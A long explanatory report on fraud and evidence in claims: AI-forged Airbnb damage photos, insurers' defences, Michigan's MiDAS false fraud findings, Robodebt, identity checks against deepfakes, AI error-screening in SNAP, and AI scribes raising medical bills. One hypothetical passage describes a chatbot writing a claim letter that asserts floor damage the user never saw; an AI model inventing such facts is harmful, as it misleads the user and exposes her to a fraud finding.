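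Airbnb has since changed its rules. Its *Legal terms* now require evidence for a damage claim to be legitimate and verifiable, and to contain no AI-generated content. The trade site Rental Scale-Up links the change, which was part of an update dated 20 April, to the Manhattan dispute. It says the ban also covers AI-modified evidence. A ban that broad would give Airbnb a simple reason to reject a forgery, but it could also exclude a genuine photo that an honest host had sharpened with AI.

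The second dispute arose after a French tourist called Alban stayed at two properties in Hobart, Australia, in August and September 2026. mako's *המארח ב-Airbnb דרש כסף על סתימה באסלה* (2026), an Israeli account of an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that he left a one-star review after an argument about checking out. The host then sought A$1,755 for a blocked toilet and extra cleaning. The evidence included two invoices and a photograph of an overflowing toilet.

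Alban posted the picture online to ask whether people thought it was fake. IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) says that Reddit users reportedly found a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that Google's AI tools add to images. ABC then checked the picture with Google's detector, which showed that someone had created or edited it with Google's AI. Such a watermark is strong evidence, but its absence proves little because a forger can use another company's tool.

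ABC also found problems without using image analysis. Neither company named on the invoices matched a real business, their registration numbers were invalid, and emails to them bounced. None of the addresses housed a business of the kind described. An insurer could check a registration number automatically at almost no cost, and the check would work equally well on an invoice forged by hand.

Airbnb rejected the host's request and refunded Alban. By then he had moved his flight home ten days earlier because he feared running out of money. The host also accused him of other things, including bringing unapproved guests, which he denies. In both disputes, the guest had to find the flaws in the evidence, and someone with less time or confidence might have paid.

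### Making evidence harder to fake

Insurers can make forgery harder by controlling how claimants take photographs. With guided capture, the claimant takes photos in the insurer's app, which prompts for particular angles and blocks uploads from the phone's gallery. Several angles also help prevent innocent errors, such as mistaking a reflection for a dent, because only the reflection shifts across the car door as the camera moves. A forger can still point the camera at a screen showing a fake picture, but producing a consistent set of views takes more work than editing one image.

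Guided capture suits people who have a recent smartphone, a good connection and damage that is still there. It is harder for someone who can't hold a phone steady or walk around a car, or whose house has lost power in a storm. A family that sensibly mops up a flood to save the floor destroys some of its evidence. Owners can't photograph a bicycle after it is stolen, and those who didn't think to do so beforehand are no less honest than those who did. Which? describes a similar problem for holidaymakers, who rarely photograph a rental when they arrive and may be charged for damage that was already there.

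A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows how the file was captured and edited. If a device supports these records, a claimant can use an ordinary camera app. The device calculates a short code from each picture and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one pixel produces a different code, which no longer matches the signature. Editing software can add its own signed entry, so an insurer could see that a claimant only brightened a picture.

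The record shows where a file came from, but not whether the event was real. A genuine photograph of a car that its owner damaged deliberately would pass, and so might a photograph of a convincing printed fake. Many honest pictures will have no record because they were taken on an old phone or sent through a messaging app that removed it. An insurer can reasonably pay faster when there is a valid record, but treating a missing one as suspicious would penalise the honest claimants who sent these pictures.

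Insurers sometimes destroy evidence that a photo is genuine. A fraud specialist quoted by Insurance Times warns that the way insurers accept and manage files can remove key metadata, the information stored with a photo about when and how it was taken. Keeping the original file would cost an insurer little and would protect honest claimants who later need that evidence.

Shared databases help insurers detect fraud that crosses companies, such as several claims for the same car or many invoices with one bank account. In Verisk's survey, only 27% of insurers described their sharing of suspicious images and documents as strong and highly effective. Australian insurers are now working together against fake claims (Insurance Business, *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together*, 2026). Searching for repeated pictures will become less useful as AI tools make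 it easy to create a new picture for each claim, but bank accounts and phone numbers are harder to replace.

A shared database also spreads mistakes. If one insurer wrongly records a photograph as fake, the claimant may face suspicion or refusal from other insurers without knowing why. Insurers could limit the damage by sharing only facts, such as a reused invoice number, and not unconfirmed suspicions or detector scores. Claimants also need a way to see and correct what insurers share about them.

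Inspections remain the best check on whether damage exists, because AI can alter a photo but not the car or house itself. They cost more and take longer than reviewing photos, and they are hard on people who need their car for work or can't take a day off to let an inspector in. They also fail when the claimant has already repaired the damage or thrown the ruined carpet away. An insurer that inspected a small random sample of claims, including ones its software had rated safe, would learn how much fraud it was missing, which can't be worked out from a count of suspect claims like Aviva's.

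### When honest claimants come under suspicion

Realistic fakes also make genuine evidence less convincing. An investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark worries that people are dismissing real footage as AI-made (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*). Consumers have a similar fear, with 36% telling Verisk that a legitimate claim being mistakenly flagged and denied was a main concern. Only higher premiums for honest customers worried more of them.

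Doubt about whether digital evidence is real can also help dishonest claimants. Insurers sometimes film people who claim to have serious injuries, and Insurance Times reports that claimants have begun to challenge insurers' digital evidence as AI-made or altered. Some of these challenges may be right, so an insurer should be ready to produce the original recording and explain who made it. It would be unfair to hold policyholders to a stricter standard of evidence than the insurer's own investigators.

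Chatbots can also lead people with real losses to claim for damage that didn't happen. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that water came through her ceiling and soaked the carpet, and asks it to write a strong claim. It might describe "extensive damage to the carpet, underlay and floorboards", although she never looked under the carpet. She sends the letter because it sounds professional, and an inspector later finds the floorboards dry. In an opinion piece for an insurance magazine, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) argues that insurers and technology providers have a responsibility to act as more consumers use AI to handle claims.

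Aviva says it rejects an entire home claim if it finds exaggeration in it. This rule helps deter people from deliberately adding a television to a genuine burglary claim. But applying it to the woman with the wet carpet would wrongly treat her careless sentence as fraud and leave her to pay for damage that her policy covers.

An insurer could prevent much of this by asking for facts separately from the letter. A form could ask which damage the claimant saw, which she only suspects, and whether she used an AI tool to prepare the description or the photographs. Answering yes would not hurt her claim, since help with writing is valuable to people who struggle with forms. If the evidence still conflicted, the insurer could show her the disputed sentence or part of the picture and let her correct it before anyone decided whether she had lied. A fraudster could also use this chance to withdraw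 a lie, so the insurer might offer it only once and keep a record of the change.

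## Michigan's benefit agencies: false fraud findings, identity fraud and new AI checks

Like an insurer, a government agency can refuse to pay a claim it doubts. It can also take back money it paid years earlier by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did this to thousands of people because its software had labelled them as fraudsters. During the pandemic, the same agency relaxed its checks and lost billions of dollars to fraud. Another Michigan department now uses AI to look for mistakes in food assistance.

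### How MiDAS found fraud

Unemployment insurance in the United States pays a weekly benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. People who quit usually don't qualify, and anyone who earns money while claiming must report it. In October 2013, Michigan switched to a new computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), under a contract worth more than $47 million. Around the same time, the state's unemployment agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

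In a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software ran on logic trees, chains of fixed if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor programmed. It compared employers' records with claimants' records, going back six years, and flagged people when the two differed.

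Some of these differences came from how the agency calculated weekly earnings. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. According to a lawsuit that Undark describes, Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he said he was out of work. The consulting firm CSG had recommended spreading earnings this way, but only if the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

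In other cases, the employer and the worker disagreed. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, while Colvin believed the company had laid her off. Her lawyer told Undark that MiDAS automatically assumed the employer was right. When the employer finally testified, in late 2019, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. American firms usually pay higher unemployment taxes after their former workers claim benefits, so a rule that always favours the employer's version gives firms a reason to describe a dismissal as a resignation.

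Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it. The software sent each person a questionnaire and allowed 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If the person didn't reply, the software's logic trees produced a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. An honest person who had never seen the form could easily incriminate herself this way, and a fraudster could learn which answers were harmless and choose them.

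The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, did not answer a questionnaire the agency sent after her former employer said she had quit. The agency told her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then take part of each pay cheque from their employer. A lawyer told Michigan Public (2015) that the agency did not need to go to court for this.

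Harsh penalties can deter fraud, as they do in the audit model for insurance claims, but only if dishonest claimants are more likely to incur them than honest ones. If honest claimants face nearly the same risk, the penalties mostly discourage people from claiming at all. Bridge Michigan reported that the share of Michigan's jobless residents who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. Laws that the state passed in 2011 also restricted eligibility, so MiDAS may explain only part of the fall.

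### How many findings were wrong

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed all the unappealed findings from the preceding 22 months and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The numbers of reversals in the table are calculated from the percentages in that publication.

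| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Software, then staff | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

News reports more often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the software's findings, which Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). The 85% figure is more reliable because it covers all of the software's findings.

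The share of reversals was roughly half as high when staff were involved (44% rather than 85%), but 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. One reason is that employees could apply the same logic trees as the software. An employee who must find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered adds little protection. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start, so we can't tell from the gap exactly how much the staff helped.

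The state reported that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said that 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 of about 28,000 further cases involved wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some of those claimants may have concealed earnings. The 85% is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who were innocent may be somewhat lower.

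The agency has acknowledged that errors in the system led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). More than a thousand people filed for bankruptcy. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He declared bankruptcy, went without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement before a judge dismissed the charge. A sheriff's office turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and her debt to the state. A judge did not dismiss her case until 2020.

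In 2017 the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Its fund of penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year, so the agency had profited from its mistakes. Even if no one wanted false findings, managers who see revenue rise after a new system starts have less reason to ask whether it works.

### Why notice and a chance to answer failed

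On paper, claimants could answer the accusation and then appeal. In practice, this protection broke down at every stage:

1. The questionnaire gave no grounds for suspicion. It mentioned "a question of eligibility" but left out what the employer had reported, so Grifka, for example, could not have known that he needed to show which weeks he had worked. It also lacked a clear warning that silence would lead to a fraud finding, which the older form had included.
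2. Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency posted it to an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits stopped, or mailed it to an address they had left.
3. The logic trees turned certain answers directly into a finding of intent. Claimants could add a statement and evidence, but nobody had to weigh these before the software decided.
4. The decision explained only half of the accusation. One notice gave the reason for the overpayment. A second notice, with the same title and form number, told the claimant that she had intentionally misled the agency, without any evidence of intent.
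5. The 30 days for an appeal often ran out before people knew about the decision. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. People who phoned for help seldom got through, as state auditors found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

The agency did not follow some of the better advice it received. CSG urged it to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to remove some of the innocent explanations from the questionnaire. But CSG also recommended explaining the accusation in bold text, stating how much money was at stake and having an examiner review the software's recommendations. The agency adopted a new form with incriminating options but left out the clearer explanations. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had also advised against using the logic trees for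 fraud, without success.

Better forms would not have solved every problem. Cahoo admitted periodically deleting emails from the agency. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had not updated her address and conceded that she had mistakenly reported the wrong wages. Even so, the process depended little on reaching her. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds even though several letters came back as undeliverable. The software had moved her cases from one stage to the next within seconds, between 8pm and 1am.

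In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that it must investigate fully and let people rebut an allegation before finding fraud, and that an automated system could not make the finding. The agency's director disputed this, although she had already turned off the automated findings. The state settled a separate federal lawsuit in 2017 and agreed to review the old findings. The state then passed a law banning fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified.

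Two lawsuits tested whether anyone would have to pay for the harm. Grant Bauserman had protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September it concluded that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had concealed nothing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process under the state constitution. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature can create such a right.

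The state had already returned Bauserman's money, but others were still waiting. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) counted more than 3,000 recipients, which is less than a tenth of those the agency wrongly accused.

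The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, the federal case, fared less well. In 2021, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaires were plainly inadequate. Applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, he noted that the stakes for claimants were enormous and that adding a basic reason to the form would have cost little. The appeals court reversed his decision in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* By then only four individual plaintiffs remained, and all had stopped receiving benefits before they were accused. The agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. The appeals judges found that no earlier case clearly prohibited this, so the two remaining supervisors were immune from damages. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending.

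Earlier in the case, in 2019, the appeals court had rejected state officials' argument that the software was to blame for the false findings. The judges replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that officials could otherwise escape liability for violating people's rights simply by using new technology.

Australia made a very similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits. Someone who worked for half the year and truthfully claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe money, and had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. It had unlawfully claimed over A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal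 commission, a type of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal". In both countries, officials averaged income to estimate what people had earned in particular weeks, then left claimants to disprove the result. Robodebt generally demanded repayment without accusing people of fraud, whereas MiDAS added a finding of intent and a penalty of up to four times the debt.

### Identity theft during the pandemic

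In spring 2020, new unemployment claims in Michigan rose from about 5,000 a week to a peak of more than 388,000, as Axios reported in *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). Families needed money at once, and the state unemployment agency could not examine so many claims. The agency defended its later record in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), noting that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to pay people quickly.

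Congress had also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. These applicants often had no employer who could confirm their work, and at first they could certify their own eligibility without documents. Michigan took further shortcuts, and the accounting firm Deloitte found that these had exposed the state to hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Audit*. Agency employees can approve false claims that would otherwise be rejected, yet state auditors later discovered that the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new employees, as WKAR reported in *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022).

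Organised thieves took advantage of these weaknesses. They could buy names, birth dates and Social Security numbers stolen in earlier data breaches, file claims in several states and direct the money to prepaid cards or new bank accounts. Victims might learn of a claim only when a letter arrived from the agency.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies, which works badly against identity fraud. A rule that treats inconsistency as dishonesty may block a real worker's claim and pay a thief's. The worker may have two part-time jobs, an old address and a former employer who disputes why she left, while the thief can submit a stolen identity with a tidy work history and no employer to contradict it.

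Simple comparisons between claims would have caught much of the theft. The US Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments to just four groups: people who used a Social Security number in more than one state, used a dead person's number, used a federal prisoner's number, or applied with a suspicious email address. These checks don't require judging a claimant's intentions, and most honest people would never notice them.

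The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud had taken $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total. Deloitte estimated that Michigan lost about $8.5 billion to fraud between March 2020 and September 2021. It attributed about $2.8 billion to stolen identities and $5.7 billion to people who had probably misrepresented their own circumstances. Estimates of misrepresentation are less certain because they depend on judging intent, and Michigan had already made such judgments wrongly on a large scale.

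By contrast, the state claimed in December 2021 that its current fraud rate was only 0.57% (State of Michigan, *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti-fraud measures to protect unemployed workers*, 2021). The figure came after emergency claims had fallen, so the two estimates do not directly conflict. But a low rate can also mean that an agency is missing fraud. Recovering stolen money was much harder than preventing its theft. By the end of 2023, Michigan had charged 162 people, secured 90 convictions and recovered more than $90 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023), or about 1% of Deloitte's estimate.

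The rush also harmed people who had claimed in good faith. The agency changed its rules after paying benefits, and Bridge Michigan reported in July 2021 that 648,000 people might have to repay them. The agency ordered some workers to repay before it had ruled on their protests. Michigan agreed to a $55 million settlement with these workers (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). Something similar had happened to Bauserman, though by this time employees rather than software made the fraud findings.

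### Checking documents and faces

Many states responded to identity theft by asking claimants to verify their identity online. In a typical check by a company such as ID.me, a claimant photographs a driving licence and then takes a picture or video of her face. Software looks for signs that the licence is forged and compares its photograph with her face. A liveness check tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking her to move or shining coloured light on her skin. If the software cannot verify her, she may have to show her documents to an employee on a video call.

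These checks make identity fraud harder, since a thief who has bought a list of Social Security numbers now needs a convincing licence and a matching face for every claim. But matching a face to a document doesn't help if the document is a good forgery. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man claimed unemployment benefits in California under other people's names. He made false driving licences with photographs of himself, sometimes in a wig, and took selfies to match. Comparing his photographs with those in official licence records would have exposed him, provided that California could obtain the records of the people he was impersonating.

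A failed identity check, like any fraud flag, is weaker evidence of fraud when fraud is rare. Suppose a check stops 95% of thieves and wrongly stops 5% of honest people. If thieves file 40% of claims, as they might during a wave of attacks, about 93% of the people it stops are thieves. If thieves file only 5% of claims, half of the people it stops are honest. An agency that still treats a failed check as near-certain fraud after the wave has passed will be wrong much more often, even though the software has not changed.

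Honest people who fail these checks often have an old phone, a poor internet connection, a cracked camera or a licence in a previous name. Some face-matching systems also make more mistakes with certain ethnic groups. A video call gives these people another chance, but the wait can be long. A congressional investigation of ID.me found that people in several states waited hours on average for a call in April 2021. Someone without savings can lose another day of job-hunting or another week's benefit as a result.

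Some claims about how much fraud such checks prevent are more reliable than others. In August 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported blocking 10,000 false claims made with stolen identities (*UIA blocks thieves who tried to submit 10,000 bogus jobless claims*, 2023). The agency noticed a sudden rise in attempts, which is good evidence of an organised attack. The number of people who start a face check and never finish is harder to interpret, because it may include eligible workers whose phones kept rejecting the picture as well as thieves who gave up. An agency that counts every abandoned claim as prevented fraud will overstate its success, especially if honest people find the check hard to use.

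AI has since made faces easier to fake. Fraudsters can animate a stolen photograph or replace their own face with another person's during a live video. In an injection attack, they feed the fake video into the verification software as if it came from the phone's camera, which avoids the visible signs of filming a screen. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned in November 2024 that banks were increasingly reporting suspected deepfakes, particularly false identity documents, in attempts to pass identity checks. The warning did not establish how often such attempts succeed, and benefit agencies may face different attackers from banks.

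Agencies can make injection attacks harder by accepting video only from a trusted app on a secure phone, but this excludes people who rely on a library computer. A stricter liveness test creates a similar problem for people who struggle to follow the instructions. Because the fakes will keep improving, agencies do better to combine a moderately strict face check with evidence that is hard to replace, such as a bank account's history. They can also offer verification in person, which requires one visit from an honest claimant but a separate visit for each identity a thief has stolen.

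### AI that looks for errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. States run the programme, and the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) describes how Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought or built AI tools to find errors in SNAP cases before a new law makes those errors expensive.

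The national payment error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and most errors are unintentional, so it should not be read as a fraud rate. If a family should receive $300 a month but gets $200, the missing $100 counts as an error. So does an overpayment to a waitress whose hours changed after she applied, or to a family whose rent a caseworker typed incorrectly.

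The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, will require most states with an error rate of at least 6% to pay part of the cost of benefits. The payments are due to begin in fiscal year 2028. The table shows the annual cost to a hypothetical state that distributes $3 billion in benefits.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 6% | None | None |
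| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $300 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $450 million |

If this state reduced its error rate from 10% to 9.9%, it would correct $3 million in payments and save $150 million. If it then reduced the rate to 8.1%, it would correct another $54 million and save nothing more. States are therefore in the same position as the Colombian families who needed a score of 47, because a tiny change at the threshold matters more than a large one elsewhere. States also measure the error rate from a sample of cases, so luck alone could move a state across a threshold.

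Based on error rates for 2025, Brookings found that 35 states might have to contribute. Congress allowed some states with especially high rates to delay their payments by up to two years. In *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the cost shift, criticises this as unfair to states with better accuracy. A state just short of qualifying for the delay could even benefit from making more mistakes. The Center also warns that a state might leave SNAP.

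A state can lower its payment error rate by paying people more accurately or by serving fewer people with complicated cases. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 households have steady incomes and an error rate of 4%, while 200 have irregular earnings and an error rate of 25%. If all receive equal benefits, the overall rate is 8.2%. The state then demands so many extra documents that half the households with irregular earnings give up and lose their food assistance. Those 100 households no longer count toward the error rate, which falls to 6.3%. This halves the state's share of the cost, even though it is no better at calculating benefits.

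A separate measure counts wrongful refusals, but the new cost-sharing formula does not use it. In the terms of strategic classification, the state is now the one being scored, and it can game the score by turning away difficult cases. States have been accused of gaming this score before. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had submitted misleading error rates, which had earned them bonuses. Much more money is at stake under the new law.

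The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses AI and fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves an application. Within three months, it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, which is less than $9 per review and still unconfirmed. But if the reviews helped the state fall below a threshold, they could save far more than the value of the errors.

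Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the analytics company SAS. The software gives each potential error a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely errors. SAS says the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. At that rate, the state would recover its cost in about eight months if every overpayment were genuine. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. SAS was one of three contractors that the *Cahoo* plaintiffs originally sued over MiDAS.

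There is a good case for using such tools, because finding a mistake before the first payment is much kinder than demanding the money back years later, as the unemployment agency did. A caseworker who sees that an applicant has entered her weekly wage as a monthly one can call her. Route Fifty's *How automated data can help states address new SNAP requirements* (2025) argues that automated checks can also speed up decisions, free staff for complex cases and reduce the number of people who lose benefits through paperwork problems. An accurate tool could also find underpayments, which a state has the same financial reason to correct.

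Officials in all three states say the software assists caseworkers and does not decide who gets benefits. Nevada also says it has not led to any wrongful refusals or delays. But the 44% reversal rate for MiDAS cases that involved staff is a reason to ask what caseworkers do when the software flags an application. A worker with hundreds of files may treat a flag as an instruction to request more documents, which takes her a minute but may take the applicant days. If the applicant misses the deadline, the state can refuse benefits for missing paperwork without anyone deciding whether the flag was right.

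Critics have focused on the lack of evidence. Seven members of Congress from Florida objected to the state's plan to spend $4 million on what they called "new and relatively unproven technology". Advocates in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warn that such systems show little sign of safeguards. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case, the figure that would best distinguish it from MiDAS.

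The state could find out by having experienced caseworkers review a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without knowing which had been flagged. It could also publish how many underpayments the tool finds, and how many applicants give up or lose their benefits after a flag. If MiCARA works as intended, the error rate should fall while eligible families stay in the programme.

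## Medical billing when AI writes claims and AI reviews them

Unlike people who claim benefits in Michigan, American patients seldom have to describe their own circumstances, because a doctor or hospital records what is wrong with them, chooses the billing codes and collects the payment. The doctor or hospital is therefore the claimant and writes most of the evidence for its own claim, increasingly using AI to draft it. Insurers and Medicare, the federal health programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, also use AI to decide which bills to reduce or refuse.

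### From a visit to a payment

Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her doctor about back pain. The doctor writes a note, and a coder or a computer program turns it into standard codes for her conditions and the visit. Visits have levels, which since 2021 have depended mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. A note that mentions only her back might support level 3. If the doctor also adjusted her diabetes medicine and recorded this, the note might support level 4. The trade publisher HLTH (2026) puts the difference between one level and the next at roughly $10 to $40.

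The reward for a fuller note depends on who pays for the care, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in a policy brief on AI and the "coding arms race". In fee-for-service medicine, insurers pay doctors for each visit or procedure and hospitals for each stay, so a higher code directly earns more money. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer is also a claimant, because the government pays it a sum for each member. That sum is adjusted by a risk score, which depends on the member's recorded diagnoses. If a typical member brings in $1,000 a month and one more recorded condition raises her score by a tenth, the insurer gains $1,200 a year, even if nobody treats the condition. Her doctor gets a share only if the contract with the insurer provides for it.

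### Upcoding before generative AI

Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or service than the facts support. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured how much more illness insurers record in Medicare Advantage than doctors do in traditional Medicare. They tracked each county's average risk score as more people joined private plans, because healthier people may prefer those plans and a direct comparison of the two groups would be skewed. Switching doesn't change a person's health, so if both systems recorded illness the same way, the county's average would stay the same no matter who switched.

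Average risk scores rose. Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans had scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare, and that the difference cost the public billions of dollars. At that rate, a county's average score rises by 0.6% to 1.6% when a tenth of its people on Medicare switch to private plans.

Some of the extra diagnoses in private plans must be true, so this gap is not a fraud rate. Diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare, so doctors there have little reason to record every long-standing condition. The government reduces payments to all Medicare Advantage insurers to offset their more intense coding, which takes as much from an insurer that codes accurately as from one that exaggerates.

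Billed severity was also rising elsewhere before AI tools became common. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that the share of office visits that doctors billed under one of the higher codes for existing patients grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. Any study of AI and billing has to separate the software's effect from this trend.

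### AI scribes and higher bills

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note. Many doctors value it because it saves them hours of typing in the evening. The review *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It covered 1.2 million visits at the University of California San Francisco's health system and measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week, or about $3,044 more a year for each doctor. Payers did not refuse a larger share of their claims.

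At the same rates, 0.04 RVUs are worth about $1.30. By HLTH's figures, a doctor could get that increase by billing between one in 30 and one in 8 visits a level higher. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the extra revenue came from extra care. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the rest reflected more accurate coding or upcoding. The doctors also chose whether to use the tool.

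Some health systems report much larger effects. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where doctors' RVUs rose by 11% and the number of recorded diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14%. At Texas Oncology, average diagnoses per visit grew from 3.0 to 4.1. The Riverside figures come from the scribe's vendor, which benefits from showing that its product pays for itself. Riverside's Charles Frazier attributes the higher coding to "more complete" notes, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*.

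Insurers suspect that the hospitals are exaggerating. Blue Cross Blue Shield, a group of American health insurers, linked AI-powered coding tools to $663 million in hospital inpatient spending, and more aggressive coding to at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. According to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*, the inpatient claims covered about 62 million members over three years, so the inpatient figure is about $11 per member. Trilliant studied six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes and found that their outpatient billing shifted towards higher levels.

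HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* notes that in both analyses, patients' records showed more severe illness without a matching change in treatment. For example, at the hospitals where case complexity had grown fastest, the share of maternity patients with a code for anaemia after blood loss rose from 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% in early 2025, but treatment did not rise to match. This mismatch is a warning sign, but mild anaemia may need no treatment, and doctors may previously have left it out of the record. Picking the hospitals with the fastest growth also makes the change look larger than it would at a typical hospital.

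The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI and coding unsubstantiated. It points to an ageing population and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Ageing is a weak explanation for the maternity figures. Past under-coding is a better argument for the hospitals. Trilliant suggests that doctors may have billed too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for false claims. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, told TechTarget (*How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*) that AI tools are better at following the billing rules and may be "pushing the envelope a little bit".

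Both sides could be right, and total bills can't settle the dispute, because adding a true diagnosis that a doctor used to omit raises the payment as much as adding a false one. Dai and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which auditors compare the audio of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes. The recordings would show whether the doctor and patient discussed the condition, but not whether the diagnosis was correct. Because patients tell doctors very private things, health systems would need to restrict who hears the recordings and delete them after the audit.

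### When insurers cut the bill

Insurers can act before such audits. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically "downcoding" many level 4 and 5 visits, lowering them by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. An insurer can also cut the fees it pays all doctors and hospitals when it next negotiates with them.

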